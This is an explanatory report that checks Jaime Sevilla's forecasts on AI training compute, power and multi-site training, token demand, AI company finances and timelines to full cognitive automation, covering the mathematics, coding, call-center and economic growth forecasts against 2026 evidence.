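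The 2e29 forecast is on track. Power at single sites is the tightest constraint, as the group expected, unless companies can train one model across several sites.

### One giant site or many smaller ones?

In October 2025, Sevilla and Troynikov designed a hypothetical 10 GW training cluster spread across 23 sites in the eastern US, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and linked by 4,800 km of optical fiber. It could complete a training run of 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days.

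Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its own part of every batch of text. The sites would then exchange their results, so all the copies could make the same update before the next batch. A batch would take a little under five seconds to process, and the exchange about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

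Sevilla and Troynikov still expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because one site is simpler to run and suits any training method. Companies would spread training across distant sites only when they could not get enough power in one place. The two therefore thought power was unlikely to slow scaling much.

This forecast is on track. The largest sites of 2026 are single campuses of around a gigawatt, and much larger ones are due in 2027 and 2028. Microsoft has planned for several gigawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, but it also wants to connect its large data centers so that they can train models together.

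Sevilla was more doubtful about volunteers and small companies pooling their computers over the internet to train models. Writing alone in December 2025, he found that such training was growing about 20x a year and technically feasible at frontier scale. But he thought it unlikely that these groups would gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade, according to Epoch AI.

### Demand for tokens

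Companies also need chips to run their models for customers, which leaves fewer for training. In May 2026 Emberson and Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. They calculated how long the chips take to process a request and generate an answer, then corrected the result using 111 real tests. The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million when each request contained 128,000 tokens, as can happen when AI agents work on large programs.

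Demand was much harder to measure. They estimated it at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, partly from how heavily engineers at Apple and Meta were using AI. They put its growth at about 10x a year, because token counts had been rising that fast at Google and across all providers. Supply was growing only 3.4x a year. On these figures, a shortage was near or had already begun, especially for long requests. They predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones.

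The growth figure for demand is the weakest part of the analysis. Token counts include the output of small, cheap models, so they may overstate growth in demand for large ones, as Emberson and Sevilla acknowledged. Epoch also found in November 2026 that supply for agents had risen 4.6x in a year, which is faster than Emberson and Sevilla estimated but still less than half of 10x. The same month, Epoch reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, which supports the idea of a shortage. The price forecast can't be scored because it had no date or amount.

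### Will the money last?

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. At that price, the 6 GW needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $230 billion. The industry's capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, though many companies and sites share that money.

In the long run, customers have to pay for scaling. In September 2025, AI companies' revenue was in the tens of billions of dollars a year and roughly tripling annually. Sevilla and Edelman thought tripling would be very hard to keep up, but that doubling every year until 2030 was plausible and would bring in several hundred billion dollars a year. OpenAI earned $13.1 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI cites a projection of $4.5 billion for Anthropic. Five doublings would turn that combined $17.6 billion into about $560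 billion. Revenue has kept pace with that forecast so far. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualized revenue above $20 billion, and by May 2026 Epoch put the two companies' annualized revenue in the tens of billions.

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated what OpenAI earned and spent while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and the cost of running its models about $4 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%. Staff, marketing and administration took up nearly all of the gross profit, and a revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft probably led to a loss. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out, far more than the $2 billion of gross profit it earned while GPT-5 was its main model.

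Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin* reported that the first version of the analysis, in January, put the gross margin at 50%. Sevilla and his co-authors lowered that estimate in March after learning more about OpenAI's costs. The main conclusion holds either way, because even a 50% margin would have meant only $3 billion in gross profit. They compared a leading model to infrastructure that loses its value within months, since rivals soon release something better. But they thought it "very possible" that AI companies would become profitable, because revenue was growing so fast. They gave no date or probability, so this forecast can't be scored.

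Costs have kept rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about twice its projected revenue for the whole of 2025. In June, Epoch expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need savings or outside money to keep expanding at that pace. But in an August study of Anthropic, Epoch judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

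Investors became less sure about AI in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) had argued that AI companies would profit only if customers' total spending kept rising, and that investors would demand wider margins once OpenAI and Anthropic went public.

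Two days before the sell-off, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The four limits in the 2024 report did not include local consent. Local opposition could also weaken Sevilla's answer to the power problem, because a company that spreads training across 23 sites needs permission in many more places than one building a single campus.

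Neither the fall in shares nor the votes had visibly reduced training by December. The largest sites take up to two years to build, so a cut in investment now would mostly affect training runs in 2028 and later. Whether 2e29 FLOP is possible by 2030 depends on those runs.

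## When did he expect AI to do all cognitive work, and how do those forecasts stand?

In September 2025 Sevilla gave 2034 as the most likely year for full cognitive automation, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task a person can, at no greater cost. But he thought it would probably come later, and his median was potentially a decade later. Both dates are still years away, but AI has already solved a famous mathematics problem with some human guidance, as he expected it to do by 2030. His forecast about coding looks on track, and it is too early to score his forecasts of economic growth.

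### Early figures from Epoch

In January 2023 Sevilla co-wrote a review for Epoch AI of ten published forecasts of when AI would either transform the economy or match people in all areas. The review weighted each forecast by how much Epoch's staff said they trusted it. The five forecasts from explicit models had a combined median of 2089, and the five based on people's judgment had a combined median of 2045.

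Neither date is Sevilla's own forecast. According to the review, the weights did not necessarily reflect anyone's overall view. The 2089 figure is also fragile because it combines models with very different medians. Half the weight went to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which had a median of 2052 and estimates the compute needed for human-level AI from quantities such as the computation in a human brain. Most of the rest went to two models that relied on broad historical patterns and had medians after 2100. The review averaged the models' probabilities but took the geometric mean of odds for the human forecasters, a distinction Sevilla had come to favor on the EA Forum.

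By mid-2024 Epoch had its own model. Henshall reported that it gave a 50% chance by 2033 of AI that, if widely available, would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sevilla stressed that his colleagues' personal predictions ranged from a decade to a century away. (Time first gave the lower end as one year but corrected it the next day.) The model estimates how much compute an AI would need before readers could no longer tell its writing from a person's. Sevilla told Filan that he mostly treated this estimate as an upper bound, because writing something useful is easier than imitating a person perfectly.

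### From compute to a date

In the same interview, published in October 2024, Sevilla estimated how much compute it would take to train AI that could substitute for human scientists. He thought it would probably take more than 10^26 FLOP, because the largest models were already close to that. He also thought it would probably take less than 10^40 FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to rerun human evolution, because developers can probably create intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. He said his distribution was perhaps "pretty uniform between 10^26 and 10^36 or so", so each factor of ten in that range was about equally likely.

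He did not turn this into a date, but he roughly projected that the largest training run would reach about 1e29 FLOP by the end of the decade and that compute might grow by ten more orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2050.

Combining the two gives a reconstruction of his timeline. His range covers ten orders of magnitude, and the largest run of 2030, at 1e29 FLOP, is three above the bottom, so there is about a 30% chance that it will be big enough. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year after 2030, the largest run will reach the midpoint of his range, 1e31 FLOP, around the end of 2034.

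This reconstruction leaves out algorithmic progress, which Sevilla put at about 3x a year for language models. If his range assumed 2024 training methods, six years of progress at that rate would make a 1e29 FLOP run in 2030 equivalent to a run of about 7e31 FLOP with those methods, and the chance by then would be nearly 60%. He didn't say which methods he had in mind, and he warned Filan against taking such thresholds very seriously.

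### Why 2034 is not his median

A year later, on their podcast, Sevilla and Edelman each gave a date for full cognitive automation. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, though it's usually clear from context who is talking.

Sevilla put the date at 2034, using a method he called crude. He expected the largest model of 2030 to be as far ahead of GPT-4 in compute as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2, a factor of roughly 10,000. He thought that model would be very impressive but would still struggle with some tasks, such as fine motor control, keeping track of a strategic situation and staying coherent while acting independently. He guessed that these would take another jump about half as large in orders of magnitude, or 100-fold, and thought training runs might grow by that much more by 2034.

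A hundred times 1e29 is 1e31 FLOP, the midpoint of the range he had given Filan, so the two accounts agree on the compute and roughly on the year. But in 2025 he described 2034 as his modal date and said his median was "substantially farther than this", potentially around 2044.

The two dates differ because AI that does all cognitive work could arrive at most a few years before 2034 but many decades after it. Sevilla said he could see more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. For example, investors might decide that the returns don't justify a model ten times bigger.

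Edelman suggested, as a rough rule, that each tenfold increase in AI infrastructure takes a year longer than the last, so the first takes one year, the second two and the third three. Counting from 2025, a thousandfold increase would take until 2031. The further hundredfold increase that Sevilla wanted by 2034 would take until 2040, a delay of six years.

Sevilla gave no probability for 2034. If his uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times with a long tail, then a peak nine years after the podcast and a median nineteen years after it imply about a 20% chance by 2034. Another curve would give a different number, but quoting 2034 alone makes it sound like an even bet, when he thought AI would probably take longer.

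Edelman's own answer was 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla gave no interval, and Edelman's is a poor substitute because she doubted that her mode was as far ahead of her median as Sevilla's was of his.

He doesn't seem to have published a newer date. Epoch AI lists six pieces by him since the podcast, the latest from May 2026, and none is about timelines. He may have said more in interviews or on social media.

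### Mathematics

Sevilla made what he called a "bold prediction" that AI would basically solve one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade. He expected mathematicians to point the AI in the right direction and the AI to do most of the work. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example, though he said it might not be that one. Edelman said she would not be that surprised if AI solved it within five years.

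Less than fifteen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge's account of the work is very close to the division of labor Sevilla had described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

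Two earlier results might have met the forecast on their own. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Both problems are less well known to the public than the Riemann hypothesis, which is undoubtedly famous, so the forecast has been met four years before its deadline.

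### Code and call centers

The two disagreed more about software. Edelman expected AI to write all code by 2030, so well that checking it would feel pointless. Sevilla agreed that AI would write most or all of the code, but he expected engineers to keep reviewing most of it because companies would be nervous about software that only the AI understood. He also saw a very big gap between writing code and doing the rest of an engineer's job.

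Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. This fits Sevilla's forecast well, though an AI company is an extreme case.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. This gives Edelman some support, since quality seems to have held up even though reviewers faced twice as many changes. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker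 productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The gap Sevilla described between writing code and finishing a product remains, and his coding forecast is on track.

Sevilla also said that AI would "absolutely" be able to automate call centers at the end of the decade. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. Yet contact center and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026).

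Sevilla was describing what AI would be able to do, and employment can lag behind that by years. He also didn't specify a share of the work, so this forecast can't be scored yet. If he had meant that most of these jobs would be gone by 2030, the decline so far would be far too slow.

### Economic growth

Sevilla and Edelman both expected AI to show up in economic statistics by 2030. Sevilla thought US economic growth might rise from about 2% a year to 4% by then, and to about 10% by the mid-2030s. His rule of thumb was that automating 1% of people's tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. AI can take over each task only once, so growth stays high only while automation continues.

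The rule can be used to check the 10% figure. Epoch had estimated that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do entirely remotely, which AI could therefore take over without robots. If AI did so evenly over ten years, it would automate 3% of tasks a year and growth would reach only about 5%. Growth of 10% requires automating 8% of tasks a year, and at that pace AI would run out of remote tasks in less than four years. Under the rule, then, 10% growth could last a few years, as Sevilla first said, but not through the decade of gradual automation he also mentioned. Faster scientific progress would have to supply the rest of the growth.

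His argument for 4% growth has a gap too. He reasoned that AI companies with revenue of several hundred billion dollars a year would be enough to double the growth rate. But growth measures the yearly increase in output, not its level. If revenue doubled to $560 billion in 2030, it would rise by $280 billion, a little under 1% of a US economy of about $30 trillion. The other percentage point or so needed for 4% growth would have to come from benefits to customers beyond what they pay, or from building data centers and chip factories. Edelman thought this construction might affect the growth figures more than AI's applications would by 2030. So a year of 4% growth would not prove that AI was automating tasks at the rate Sevilla expected.

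Neither growth forecast can be scored yet. Sevilla thought growth far above 10% would require huge numbers of robots, which would take time to build. At $100,000 each, $100 billion buys only a million of them. In the story he and Edelman told, a large robot workforce exists by 2038 and AI can replace nearly all human labor by 2040.

They may have overstated the manufacturing problem. To gauge how hard it would be to produce that many robots, one of them said that the world makes about 100,000 cars a year. The real figure is around 90 million, so factories already make complicated machines on the scale a robot workforce would require.

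### Were his dates too late?

The results in mathematics are a reason to think full cognitive automation may need less compute than Sevilla assumed. He expected AI to solve open problems with a model trained on about 1e29 FLOP, but the models that did so in 2026 probably used closer to 1e27. If every other ability also needs only a hundredth of the compute he assumed, full cognitive automation would take 1e29 FLOP instead of 1e31. Under his projection of compute growth, that would move his most likely year from 2034 to about 2030.

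Mathematics is an unusually favorable case for AI, however, because a computer can check many answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Sevilla had made a similar point to Filan in 2024, and on the podcast he expected AI to be especially good in fields with objectively right answers. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about how AI will do at work that is harder to check.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, found the year's evidence for shorter timelines less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. It discussed attempts to measure performance on such tasks, including a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The episode predates the autumn's results in mathematics, but those results don't show whether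 an AI can run a cafe.

AI also struggles with some steps in ordinary office work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a staff member had ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It transferred some of the text but had trouble with the footnotes. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole job by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. In October 2025, Sevilla and two colleagues estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. By that estimate, the range of tasks AI could do limited automation more than the number of chips did.

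Slower construction of data centers could also delay the 1e31 run that his 2034 date depends on. Physical work matters less for that date because it covers only cognitive tasks, although Sevilla counted fine motor control among them. Robotics is more of a constraint on his later forecasts, for very fast growth and the replacement of human labor. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested language models on a simulated humanoid, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

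The early successes therefore justify moving his dates forward somewhat, but probably by less than the four years that mathematics alone would suggest.

### How other forecasters moved in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked a group of prominent forecasters that did not include Sevilla. Several moved to later dates during 2025, but everyone who updated their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

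According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened its timelines slightly again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

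These milestones are narrower than Sevilla's, so earlier dates for them don't necessarily contradict him. One of his colleagues expected even remote work to take about two decades to automate fully, which is close to Sevilla's median. The colleague's Epoch AI essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued that shortages of computing power for experiments and of real-world data would prevent a sudden acceleration. It also predicted that AI would become slower and more expensive to run as people gave it longer and more independent tasks.
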